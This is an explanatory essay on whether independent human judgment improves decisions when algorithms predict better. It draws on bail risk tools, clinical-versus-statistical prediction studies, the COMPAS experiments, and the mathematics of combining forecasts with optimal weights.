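# Does independent human judgment add value when algorithms predict better?

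## What is being asked, and what would count as added value?

Many decisions rest on a prediction. A judge who sets bail has to guess whether a defendant will come back to court, and a nurse has to guess whether a patient will get worse overnight. For most of history, people made such predictions by weighing the facts in their heads, which psychologists call clinical judgment even outside medicine. Mechanical prediction instead uses a fixed, reproducible rule, such as a points table, a regression formula or a trained AI model, to turn the facts of a case into a forecast. When researchers have given a person and a rule the same facts, the rule has usually predicted at least as well. These results don't settle whether the person's judgment is still worth having when a better predictor is available, or whether it mostly makes decisions worse.

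Bail is one example. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) reprints the points table that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013, which has twelve yes-or-no questions. A hypothetical defendant on a minor felony charge has lived at the same verified address for years, which adds no points. He has no verified means of support (1 point), once missed a court date on a misdemeanor (2), has misdemeanor convictions (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). His 7 points put him in the moderate band, which runs from 6 to 13 on a scale that ends at 24. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone in the low and moderate bands.

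The judge, who has twenty years on the bench, thinks the defendant will flee. She has learned that the sister who used to drive him to court has left the state, and she did not like the way he kept looking at the door. Suppose also that the points table predicted missed court dates better than she did over several thousand past cases. How much should her opinion count?

### Three comparisons

It is tempting to say "not at all", since she has the worse record. But her record bears on only one of three comparisons that people tend to run together:

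- the person alone against the algorithm alone;
- the algorithm alone against the algorithm and the person combined;
- a combination that uses her independent judgment, meaning one she recorded before she saw the algorithm's answer, against a combination that uses a judgment she formed afterwards.

A judge who predicts less accurately than an algorithm may still add value. Suppose the points table is right about eight defendants out of ten and the judge about six. If her six are all among the table's eight, she has nothing to add, and every time she departs from the table she makes things worse. But if her six include both of the cases the table got wrong, her judgment could help correct its errors.

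Achieving this gain is harder, because the court needs some sign of when to follow her. If it sided with her whenever she disagreed with the table, it would get only six out of ten right, because she is also wrong about four defendants whom the table got right. Suppose she feels sure in only three of their six disagreements, and is right in two of those three. A court that followed her in those three cases and the table in the rest would get nine right, more than either would alone.

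If she sees the table's answer before she makes up her mind, she might drop all her objections, good and bad, which leaves the court with eight. Or she might think harder, drop the four bad objections and keep the two good ones, which makes ten. We can't tell from the earlier tallies which will happen.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, similarly separate three questions in the research on courts: how well a risk tool predicts, how it compares with judges, and what happens when judges receive its advice. They point out that answering one does not settle the others. A tool may outperform judges on its own and still improve nothing, for instance because judges ignore it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, likewise compare human alone, human with AI, and AI alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also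 lists timing among the things designers of a joint system must decide.

There is a fourth comparison, the person with the algorithm against the person without it, and it is easy to mistake for evidence that the person adds something. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses the word augmentation for an improvement over the unaided human and keeps synergy for a result better than both the human and the AI on their own. The more common term for the latter is complementarity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) writes the condition as

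L(human with AI) < min{L(AI), L(human)},

where L is the expected loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. If the algorithm is already the better predictor, the smaller term on the right is the algorithm's loss, so the bar is the algorithm alone. A hospital which finds that its doctors do better with the software than without it has learned that the software helps the doctors. It has not learned that the doctors add anything to the software.

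A joint output may also equal neither input, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes. If the algorithm's forecast is 20 percent and the judge's is 60 percent, the court could act on a combined forecast of 30 percent.

### How people and algorithms share the decision

The economist Alex Albright, whose work McKay describes, sorts decision systems into four types. In the first, the human gets no algorithmic information. In the second, the human sees a prediction, and in the third, a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm dictates the outcome.

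"Moderate risk" is a prediction about what a defendant will probably do. To turn that prediction into the recommendation "release without money bail," somebody has to decide that moderate risk is low enough. Kentucky went from predictions to recommendations in June 2011 without changing the points table.

Courts elsewhere use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an American initiative that supports courts using the tool, lists nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. The PSA turns these into a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a flag for violence. The scores don't come with a recommended action, so local officials have to write a policy that connects them to one. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, Dane County, Wisconsin, uses a fixed formula that combines the scores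 with other information to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit.

Judges may reject such recommendations. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* states that they need not follow the PSA. A human decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, and APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* lists possible grounds for one, such as the severity of the charge, what lawyers and victims report, and the defendant's job or housing. The guide warns courts to limit the exceptions, or they may overshadow the rule. It also notes that someone with no criminal history who faces a first-degree violent charge will get a very low PSA score, so some jurisdictions write a higher level of supervision for such charges into their policy. People are still correcting the algorithm in these cases, but they do it once,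 in advance, for every defendant of that kind.

Human roles also differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a gate, a person without whom the process yields no decision, from a switch, a person who can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A bail judge is a gate. A clerk who watches an automated benefits system and can cancel its letters is a switch, because the letters go out even if the clerk stops paying attention.

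The algorithm's advice can also come before or after the person's judgment. In a human-first workflow, the person commits to a judgment before anyone reveals the algorithm's answer or combines the two. The person doesn't have to make the final decision. The judge in the example could write down "60 percent" and let a formula combine her number with the table's. So a court could want her information without wanting her to override the table, or the reverse.

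### What "better" means

In Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman splits error into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the variability of the errors. The mean squared error is the sum of their squares. Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 30 percent, and two judges who read the same file estimate it at 40 and 60 percent. Their average is 50, so the bias is 20 points. Each estimate is 10 points from that average, so the noise is 10. The mean squared error is 20² + 10² = 500, which matches the average of the squared individual errors, (10² + 30²) / 2. Two other judges who answered 10 and 50 percent would have no bias, but their noise of 20 would still produce a mean squared error of 400.

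An organization can find noise without knowing the true risk. Kahneman recommends giving the same case to several people who do the same job and comparing their judgments. A fixed formula shows no noise on this test because the same inputs always give the same output, though it can be as biased as any person. Noise here means variation in judgments of the same or equivalent cases that has nothing to do with the outcome. If two judges in a real courtroom differ because one of them heard about the sister, however, that variation is not noise.

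Yes-or-no forecasts need other measures. The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster caught. The weather-forecasting guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research works through an invented year in which it rained on 105 days. The forecaster had predicted rain on 82 of them, a hit rate of 0.78. There were also 38 false alarms and 222 dry days correctly forecast, so the fraction correct was (82 + 222) / 365, or 0.83. Both numbers are easy to abuse. A forecaster who predicts rain every day gets a perfect hit rate, and one who never predicts rain is right on 71 percent of days and catches nothing. (Some studies of clinical judgment use "hit rate" for the fraction correct, so it pays to check.)

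The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures ranking. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the area beneath it as the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two defendants who missed court had 9 and 5 points, and three who appeared had 2, 4 and 6. Pairing each defendant who missed court with each who appeared gives six pairs. The defendant who missed court has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order counts, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged. The AUC is also hard to apply to judges, who mostly release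 or detain defendants rather than rank them. Their decisions yield a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate, so they give one point on the plot, while the algorithm gives a whole curve.

The Brier score penalizes wrong probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happened scores 0.04, a forecast of 0.3 for one that did not happen scores 0.09, and the average is 0.065. The score depends heavily on how common the event is. If half of all defendants missed court, forecasting 50 percent for everyone would score 0.25. If a tenth did, forecasting 10 percent for everyone would score 0.09, even though it doesn't distinguish one defendant from another. Brier scores are therefore safe to compare only on the same set of cases.

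Even a perfect score on all of these would not show that a forecast is useful. The Joint Working Group gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good statistical performance alone cannot justify using a model in the clinic, because that decision must also account for the harms of different kinds of error.

### What a person might add

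Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the accuracy part of the dispute with two functions. The algorithm's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for facts about the case that the algorithm lacks and ε for noise. The main reason to keep the judge in the prediction is U, her private information. The reasons against are ε and the chance that she weighs X badly.

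Their own examples show how hard it is to tell U from ε. They put expressions of remorse under U, and demeanor and fatigue under ε, but in a courtroom remorse is largely a matter of demeanor. The Kentucky judge has one reason of each sort, the absent sister and the glances at the door, and both may feel equally solid to her. Separating them would take evidence on whether, among defendants with the same score, the ones she worries about miss court more often. If they do, she knows something the score misses. If they do not, and her colleagues worry about different defendants when they read the same files, she is adding noise. The data for this test are often incomplete, because when she keeps a man in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

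A person might also notice when the algorithm fails. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. For a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, and a physician who knows the patient can see why. Evidence of added value should count both the faulty outputs that people reject and the sound ones that they make worse, because someone who rejects every output will catch every faulty one.

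The remaining contributions do not depend on the person predicting well. Two judges can agree that a man has a 20 percent chance of missing court and still disagree about whether that justifies jail, because they differ over how bad each mistake would be. Accuracy figures cannot settle that disagreement, so the test is whether departures from the score follow reasons that the law accepts, and whether the judge applies those reasons to everyone. People may also make a system harder to game. Anyone can read Kentucky's table and see that an unverified address counts 2 points against a defendant, and if defendants start arranging their papers to suit the table, the score will become less informative. The test here is whether the link between the inputs and the outcome weakens once people know the formula, and whether a human with discretion notices.

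Responsibility is another reason to involve a human. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons lawmakers might want a human involved, and correcting errors is only one. Others include giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person it affects, having someone to hold liable, slowing the process down, and preserving jobs. They observe that a regulator may want a human there regardless of the effect on performance. For these purposes, the useful evidence is whether the human has the time and authority to change the result, and whether anyone can make her explain it. They also complain that policymakers rarely say which of the nine reasons they have in mind, and without that, no one can tell whether adding the human has worked.

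## How often do algorithms beat people who have the same facts?

Researchers have been comparing people with formulas for almost a century. In 1928, the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study of 3,000 parolees from three prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess had chosen 21 facts about each parolee, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offenses, and counted the ones that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted how the parolees would do. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, while the tally covered everyone.

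In 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted freshman grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counselors had both numbers, plus more aptitude tests, a personality inventory, a test of vocational interests, an eight-page form about things like siblings, hobbies and whether there was a quiet place to study, and an interview with each student. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), report Sarbin's results as correlations, where 0 means no linear relation between predictions and grades and 1 means a perfect positive one. For women, the counselors reached 0.69 and the equation 0.70. For men, the counselors reached 0.35 and the equation 0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that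 the predictions account for, so among men the counselors accounted for 12 percent and the equation for 20 percent.

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the field in a short book, there were about 20 such comparisons. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. (Meehl had credited one study to the clinicians, but a critic then found that its authors had inflated their statistics.)

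### The count of 136 studies

The most cited count comes from William Grove and four colleagues, who published it in full in 2000. According to Grove and Meehl, the team looked for studies in English, published since the 1920s, that predicted something about health or human behavior and gave the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction for the same individuals. They dropped comparisons in which the clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not, and studies in which each side had facts the other lacked. In the remaining studies, the formula never had more data than the clinician, and in most it had less.

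Some studies reported hit rates and others reported correlations, so the team converted both to a common scale and took the median difference within each study. They counted a difference of 0.1 or more as a clear win. A difference of 0.1 is roughly the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57.

Of the 136 studies, 63 clearly favored the mechanical method, 65 were about equal and 8 clearly favored the clinician. (Grove and Meehl's earlier summary had 64, 64 and 8.) Those eight studies had no field or profession in common, though the team had hoped to find an area where clinicians do better. Experience and years of training made little difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, the kind of evidence many of them trust most.

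The share of ties is probably too low, because the team had to leave out studies that reported only "no significant difference" without giving figures. Grove and Meehl want to count ties in the formula's favor because it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. Counting ties this way is sensible if an organization has to choose between a person and a formula. But if it is deciding whether to add a person's judgment to the formula, a tie favors adding it, provided that the person and the formula make mistakes on different cases.

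People and algorithms can also tie because both predict badly. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and a machine-learning model predicted which patients' symptoms would go into remission. The psychiatrists had an average AUC of 0.58 and the model had 0.59, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance. Both had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by predicting a 50 percent chance for everyone. Newer technology doesn't guarantee a good formula either. According to *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, such algorithms classified as low-risk more than half of the people who later went to hospital for self-harm or died by suicide, and did no better than older risk scales.

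### Later reviews

In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on mental-health predictions. In their strictest set of comparisons, statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. Lin, Jung and colleagues report in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) that Ægisdóttir's team found the advantage especially clear for violence and other crime.

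Kuncel and colleagues asked the same question about hiring and university admissions. They found 25 samples in 17 studies, and in many of them the experts knew the job and the organization well and had more information than the formula used. The average correlations with later results were:

| Outcome | Formula | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
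| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a sample of 38 students, where faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Some of the formula's advantage may not be real, because a regression fits the people in its own sample better than new people. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform the formula on any of them.

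The evidence on predicting crime used to be weaker than its reputation suggested. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, a review of nine earlier reviews, found that two thirds of the underlying studies were from the 1980s or earlier and that 89 percent had a high risk of bias. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) have since pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with people, covering 45,673 risk judgments. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after the team allowed for bias and for differences in population and setting.

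Many forensic psychologists work through a fixed list of risk factors and then give a final rating without adding up points, a method called structured professional judgment. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports that this method is about as accurate as statistical tools. Much of the disadvantage of unstructured human judgment may therefore come from how people go about the task, and a checklist may remove a good part of it.

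### Why people lose with the same facts

One reason is that people don't apply their own rules consistently. Suppose four students start college. A strong aptitude test is worth 12 more points in their final grade than a weak one, and a strong high-school record is worth 4 more. A counselor treats the two as equally important, but she also drifts up or down by 3 points from one student to the next:

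| Student | Aptitude test | High-school record | Actual grade | Counselor | Model of the counselor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | strong | strong | 78 | 81 | 78 |
| B | strong | weak | 74 | 67 | 70 |
| C | weak | strong | 66 | 67 | 70 |
| D | weak | weak | 62 | 65 | 62 |

To get the last column, a statistician fits a regression to the counselor's own predictions, without using the actual grades. The fitted model starts from 62 and adds 8 points for a strong test and 8 for a strong record. Yet its mean squared error is only 8, while the counselor's is 17. Both errors include the 8 that comes from her wrong weights, which the model copies. The other 9 in the counselor's error is 3², the noise she added by drifting.

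In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had rated personality-test profiles as more psychotic or more neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, and every equation predicted the actual psychiatric diagnosis better than the clinician it modeled. According to Grove and Meehl, the effect is small but has appeared in 15 studies on a variety of tasks.

Of course, the counselor's drifting might not be noise. She might mark student B down because she noticed something worrying that a two-fact model leaves out. Kuncel and colleagues use a framework called the lens model, which separates these possibilities. Its standard equation is

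r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

Here r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcome. Re is the accuracy of the best linear formula, Rs is how closely the judge sticks to a linear formula of her own, and G is how well her formula agrees with the best one. C is positive if she tends to predict higher than her own formula when the outcome is higher than the best formula predicts, and lower when it is lower.

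The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × Re. If Re = 0.6, G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.8, the model reaches 0.54, while a judge with no extra insight (C = 0) reaches only 0.43. She would need a C of about 0.23 to match her own model. Kuncel and colleagues report that in past research C is typically zero or very small. That is fairly strong evidence against hunches about a file that the formula also uses. It is weaker evidence against a judge who has learned something outside the file, because when the judge and the formula use only the file, C can come only from patterns that a linear formula misses.

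In 1974, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and his co-author Bernard Corrigan argued that random weights do about as well as weights taken from a clinician, provided that each fact counts in the right direction. If so, Goldberg's equations did well because they were consistent, and the clinicians' sense of what mattered most contributed little. Dawes suggested using an equal-weight model, which puts all the facts on the same scale, counts each in the right direction and adds them up. Burgess's parole tally had already worked in a similar way.

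Equal weights can work because changing the weights often changes the predictions very little. Suppose the best formula gives the aptitude test twice the weight of the high-school record. If the two facts are unrelated, that formula's predictions correlate 0.95 with those of a formula that weights them equally. If the facts themselves correlate 0.5, as test scores and school grades might, the predictions correlate 0.98. In Grove's count of studies, properly fitted weights did better than simple sums. Still, most of the expertise in an equal-weight model goes into choosing the facts and deciding whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and a person can do that once for thousands of cases.

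People may also give weight to things unrelated to the outcome. Kuncel and colleagues suspect that assessors pay too much attention to a candidate's personality or demeanor, though they present this as a possibility for further research. If they are right, it would help explain why the clinicians in Grove's studies did worse when they had interviews.

Practice doesn't reliably fix these problems. In a 1965 study, Goldberg told people immediately after each of 861 trials whether they had judged the profile correctly. They still did much worse than an equation that added up four test scores with equal weights. Most professionals get far less feedback. A bail judge, for example, may never hear what happened to the people she released.

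### Web workers against COMPAS

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) was surprising against this background. It compared COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, with 400 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with details such as age, sex, current charge and past offenses, and predicted who would offend again within two years.

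On average, the web workers were right 62 percent of the time. When Dressel and Farid pooled the workers' answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 percent. COMPAS was right 65.2 percent of the time, and the difference between it and the pooled answers was not statistically significant. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) stresses that the workers had seven facts per defendant, while COMPAS had 137.

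But Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only two facts, age and number of past convictions, did about as well as COMPAS. So the study is stronger evidence against COMPAS, or at least against using its other 135 facts, than against mechanical prediction. If two facts provide nearly all the useful information, and the experimenter puts both in a description a few lines long, people have little opportunity to go wrong.

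Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with 645 new participants and then varying the conditions. On the original data, they got nearly the same result: 64 percent for people, 65 for COMPAS and 68 for a regression model they fitted themselves.

One change Lin and colleagues made was to have participants predict a rarer outcome. In the original data, 48 percent of defendants were arrested again within two years. Only 11 percent were arrested again for a violent crime. When participants had to predict those violent-crime arrests, they were right 60 percent of the time and COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. COMPAS did no better than a rule that predicts "no violent crime" for everyone, which is also right 89 percent of the time. Participants still did poorly, given that Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was. Those who learned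 after each answer whether they were right, as everyone in Dressel and Farid's experiment had, reached 83 percent by the last ten of their 50 cases.

Some of this gap comes from where people draw the line between yes and no, rather than from how well they can tell defendants apart. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) similarly attributes differences between doctors and diagnostic rules to the different thresholds they probably used for calling a patient ill. The psychiatrists in Burgess's study may have been ahead on successes and behind on failures for the same reason.

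Ranking avoids this problem. People generally ranked defendants about as well as the statistical models did when they had only a few facts, but not when they had more. Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten more risk factors, such as work history and substance use, from a risk tool called the LSI-R. Among probationers in one southwestern state, the half whom participants considered riskiest contained 58 percent of those who later returned to prison or jail. A randomly chosen half would have contained 50 percent. The riskiest half contained 74 percent when ranked by the LSI-R and 80 percent when ranked by the regression model.

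The model used the additional facts and people did not, though the facts did not make people's predictions noticeably worse. This counts against the idea that professionals do well because they have read the whole file. However, these participants were lay people who had never met a defendant, and a judge might get more out of the file.

### Collecting facts and combining them

Grove and Meehl argue that practitioners who use both an algorithm and their own judgment still need to know which is right more often, because the two can disagree. Suppose an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school, and the dean's committee, looking at the same facts, predicts that he will do badly. The school can't both admit and reject him. Practitioners often call the comparison artificial because they use both methods, a reply Grove and Meehl find evasive.

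They are right about the admission decision, but a school could still use both in making the forecast. It could enter the committee's rating into the equation as one more fact and let past results determine its weight. Grove and Meehl have no objection to this, and say that a formula may include a skilled clinician's rating or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn". Their target is the dean who looks at the equation, listens to the committee and then settles the matter in his head, because that is clinical judgment all over again. (They make an exception for rare and decisive facts, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular moviegoer at home.)

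Most of the evidence concerns how well people combine information, rather than how well they collect it. In a 1941 study by Wittman, a 30-item scale predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions, including whether a patient's character was more "anal" or more "oral". Across all 343 patients, the scale was right for 81 percent and the psychiatric staff for 45 percent, based on averaging the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce. The psychiatrists had evidently noticed things that mattered, but combined them much less well than the scale did.

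Hiring shows the same pattern. Kuncel and colleagues include a small study by Borman of 47 trainees who had gone through structured interviews and assessment-center exercises, in which assessors watch candidates do sample tasks. An equal-weight sum of the scores correlated 0.39 with later success in training, compared with 0.30 for the assessors' overall judgments. Still, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies and found that assessors' recommendations were useful predictors of performance. Life insurers have long had a physician examine the applicant and report what she finds, but if her recommendation conflicts with a strong result in the actuarial tables, the company follows the tables.

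Most of these studies only compare the person's final judgment with the formula's prediction, so they don't show whether adding the judgment would improve the prediction. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* also tested the combination. Clinicians predicted which of their patients would stop injuring themselves and were right 63 percent of the time, against 67 percent for a machine-learning model. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model gave 65 percent, so there was no gain. The trial had only about 130 patients, though, so it could easily have missed an improvement of a few points.

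The COMPAS experiment suggests that there can be more room for improvement than one would guess from the headline figures. The pooled web workers and COMPAS agreed on 69.2 percent of the defendants. Since the workers were right on 67 percent and COMPAS on 65.2 percent, both must have been right on roughly 51 percent and both wrong on 18 or 19 percent. On the remaining 31 percent, only one was right. At best, a court that always knew which to believe would have been right on 81 or 82 percent of the defendants.

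## Why can a less accurate forecaster still improve a combined forecast?

A court that had to choose between COMPAS and the web workers would need to know in advance which was right about each defendant, but forecasts that are numbers can be combined. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 5 days, and a doctor who hasn't seen the algorithm's answer predicts 8. The hospital could plan for 5.8 days, about a quarter of the way from the algorithm's forecast to the doctor's. Over many patients, such compromises can be more accurate than the algorithm alone, even if the doctor's errors are usually larger.

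In 1969, the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out when a less accurate forecast can improve a combined one. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, they criticize the habit of discarding the worse of two forecasts, because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may use facts that the better forecast ignores, or it may assume a different relationship between the same facts. They warn that a different assumption does not always help.

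*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the monthly figures from an example that used airline traffic in 1953. Two statistical methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188. The plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150, which is 20 percent lower than the better method's. The gain came from months like July, when one forecast was 24 too high and the other was 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In November, both were 12 too high, so averaging did not reduce the error.

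### The best weight

Assume that neither the doctor nor the algorithm is biased, so that the mean squared error of each is the variance of its errors. Let A be the standard deviation of the algorithm's errors, which is roughly their typical size, and H the standard deviation of the doctor's. Let ρ be the correlation between the doctor's errors and the algorithm's. It is 1 if the doctor's error is always the same positive multiple of the algorithm's, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

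If the doctor gets a weight of w and the algorithm gets 1 − w, the combined error is w times her error plus 1 − w times the algorithm's. Squaring this and averaging over patients gives the variance of the combined forecast:

V = w²H² + (1 − w)²A² + 2w(1 − w)ρAH.

Suppose the algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 1 day and the doctor's 1.5 days, so their error variances are 1 and 2.25. If the combined forecast gives the algorithm a weight of 90 percent and the doctor 10 percent, the algorithm contributes 0.9² × 1, or 0.81, to the combined error variance. The doctor contributes 0.1² × 2.25, or about 0.02. If their errors are unrelated, the total is 0.83, which is lower than the algorithm's variance of 1 on its own.

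A small weight on a worse forecaster therefore adds little error variance of its own, because the weight is squared. Moving 10 percent of the weight from the algorithm to her also removes almost a fifth of the algorithm's error variance. The last term can offset this reduction if their errors are correlated. At this weight it equals 0.27ρ, which adds 0.05 if the correlation is 0.2 and 0.22 if it is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the total error variance is 1.05, compared with 1 for the algorithm alone, so the hospital would have done better to ignore her forecast.

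Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the best weight for the doctor:

w* = (A² − ρAH) / (A² + H² − 2ρAH).

The bottom of this fraction is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always differ by the same amount. The sign of the weight therefore depends on the top, which is positive only when

ρ < A / H.

In the example, A / H is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the doctor | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance of a plain average |
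| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

When the algorithm is a day too high, the doctor is on average ρH / A days too high. With a correlation of 0.2, that is 0.3 of a day, so moving toward her forecast usually moves toward the truth. With a correlation of 0.67, it is a full day, so her weight is zero because she repeats the algorithm's whole error and adds unrelated errors of her own. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) points out that a forecast which is only another forecast plus noise should get no weight.

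The doctor's best weight is also exactly zero, however accurate she is, whenever the algorithm already makes the best possible use of everything she knows. Her departures from its answer are then unrelated to its remaining errors. This is why people who have the same file as a well-fitted formula so often have nothing to add. If her best weight is above zero, she must be using something that the algorithm misses or handles badly.

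At correlations above 0.67, the best weight on the doctor's forecast is negative. With a correlation of 0.8, her forecast is on average 1.2 days too high when the algorithm's is 1 day too high. She exaggerates the error they share, so if her forecast is above the algorithm's, both are probably too high. For the patient with forecasts of 5 days from the algorithm and 8 from the doctor, the best combined forecast would be 4.3 days. The hospital might have trouble explaining to the doctor why her higher forecast lowered the combined one.

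Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this often helps in practice, because weight estimates are unreliable in the situations that produce negative weights. But they see no special reason to use zero as the cutoff. For unemployment forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of economists, choosing the cutoff from the data reduced errors by more than 20 percent compared with a plain average.

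### Equal weights and learned weights

A plain average needs no past data. It worked for the airline forecasts because the two methods were almost equally accurate. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of lecture notes hosted by Southern Methodist University, shows that equally accurate forecasters should get equal weights whatever their error correlation. A plain average works less well when one forecaster is clearly better. In the hospital example, it beats the algorithm only if the error correlation is below 0.25. If the doctor's errors were more than 1.73 times as large as the algorithm's, a plain average would be worse than the algorithm even if their errors were uncorrelated.

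The hospital can instead estimate the weight from past patients if it kept both forecasts and the actual length of stay. The lecture notes describe a simple regression that predicts the algorithm's error (the actual stay minus its forecast) from the gap between the forecasts (the doctor's minus the algorithm's). The slope is the weight, w. A slope of 0.26 means that for every day the doctor's forecast exceeded the algorithm's, patients stayed on average about a quarter of a day longer than the algorithm predicted. If either forecaster is biased, the notes recommend regressing the actual stay on both forecasts, each with its own coefficient, and including a constant to absorb the bias.

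The estimated weight on the human forecast will be somewhat wrong, which makes the combined forecast less accurate. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that when the weight is estimated from separate data, its uncertainty increases the error variance by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. With two forecasters, learning the weight therefore beats using the algorithm alone, on average, only if the weight's standard error is smaller than the best weight itself.

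In the hospital example, breaking even takes fewer than ten past patients if the error correlation is 0.2, about 30 if it is 0.5, and about 150 if it is 0.6. At 0.6, even the perfect weight would lower the error variance by less than 1 percent. These numbers assume that the doctor and the algorithm stay the same, so a hospital that updates its software every few months has to start collecting patients again after each update.

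Economists often find that a plain average outperforms supposedly optimal weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Claeskens and colleagues explain it by this extra term. Clemen and Winkler (1986) had already warned that the estimates can be quite unstable without a lot of data, especially when the forecasts are highly correlated. Suppose the doctor's errors are only 1.1 times as large as the algorithm's. If the hospital estimates the error correlation at 0.85, the formula gives her a weight of 0.19. If it estimates 0.95, her weight is −0.38. An estimate based on fifty past patients could easily be that uncertain. If the true correlation is 0.9, the best weight would reduce the error variance by less than a tenth of a percent compared with using the algorithm alone, while a weight of −0.38 would increase it by 4 percent.

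A compromise is to ignore the error correlation and set the weights by past accuracy, so that a forecaster with twice the mean squared error gets half the weight. Claeskens and colleagues cite Smith and Wallis, who prefer this to estimating the full formula. The doctor in the main example would get a weight of 31 percent. If the true correlation is 0.2, the combined forecast's error variance is 0.82, almost exactly what the best weight would give. If it is 0.5, the error variance is 1.01, slightly worse than the algorithm alone.

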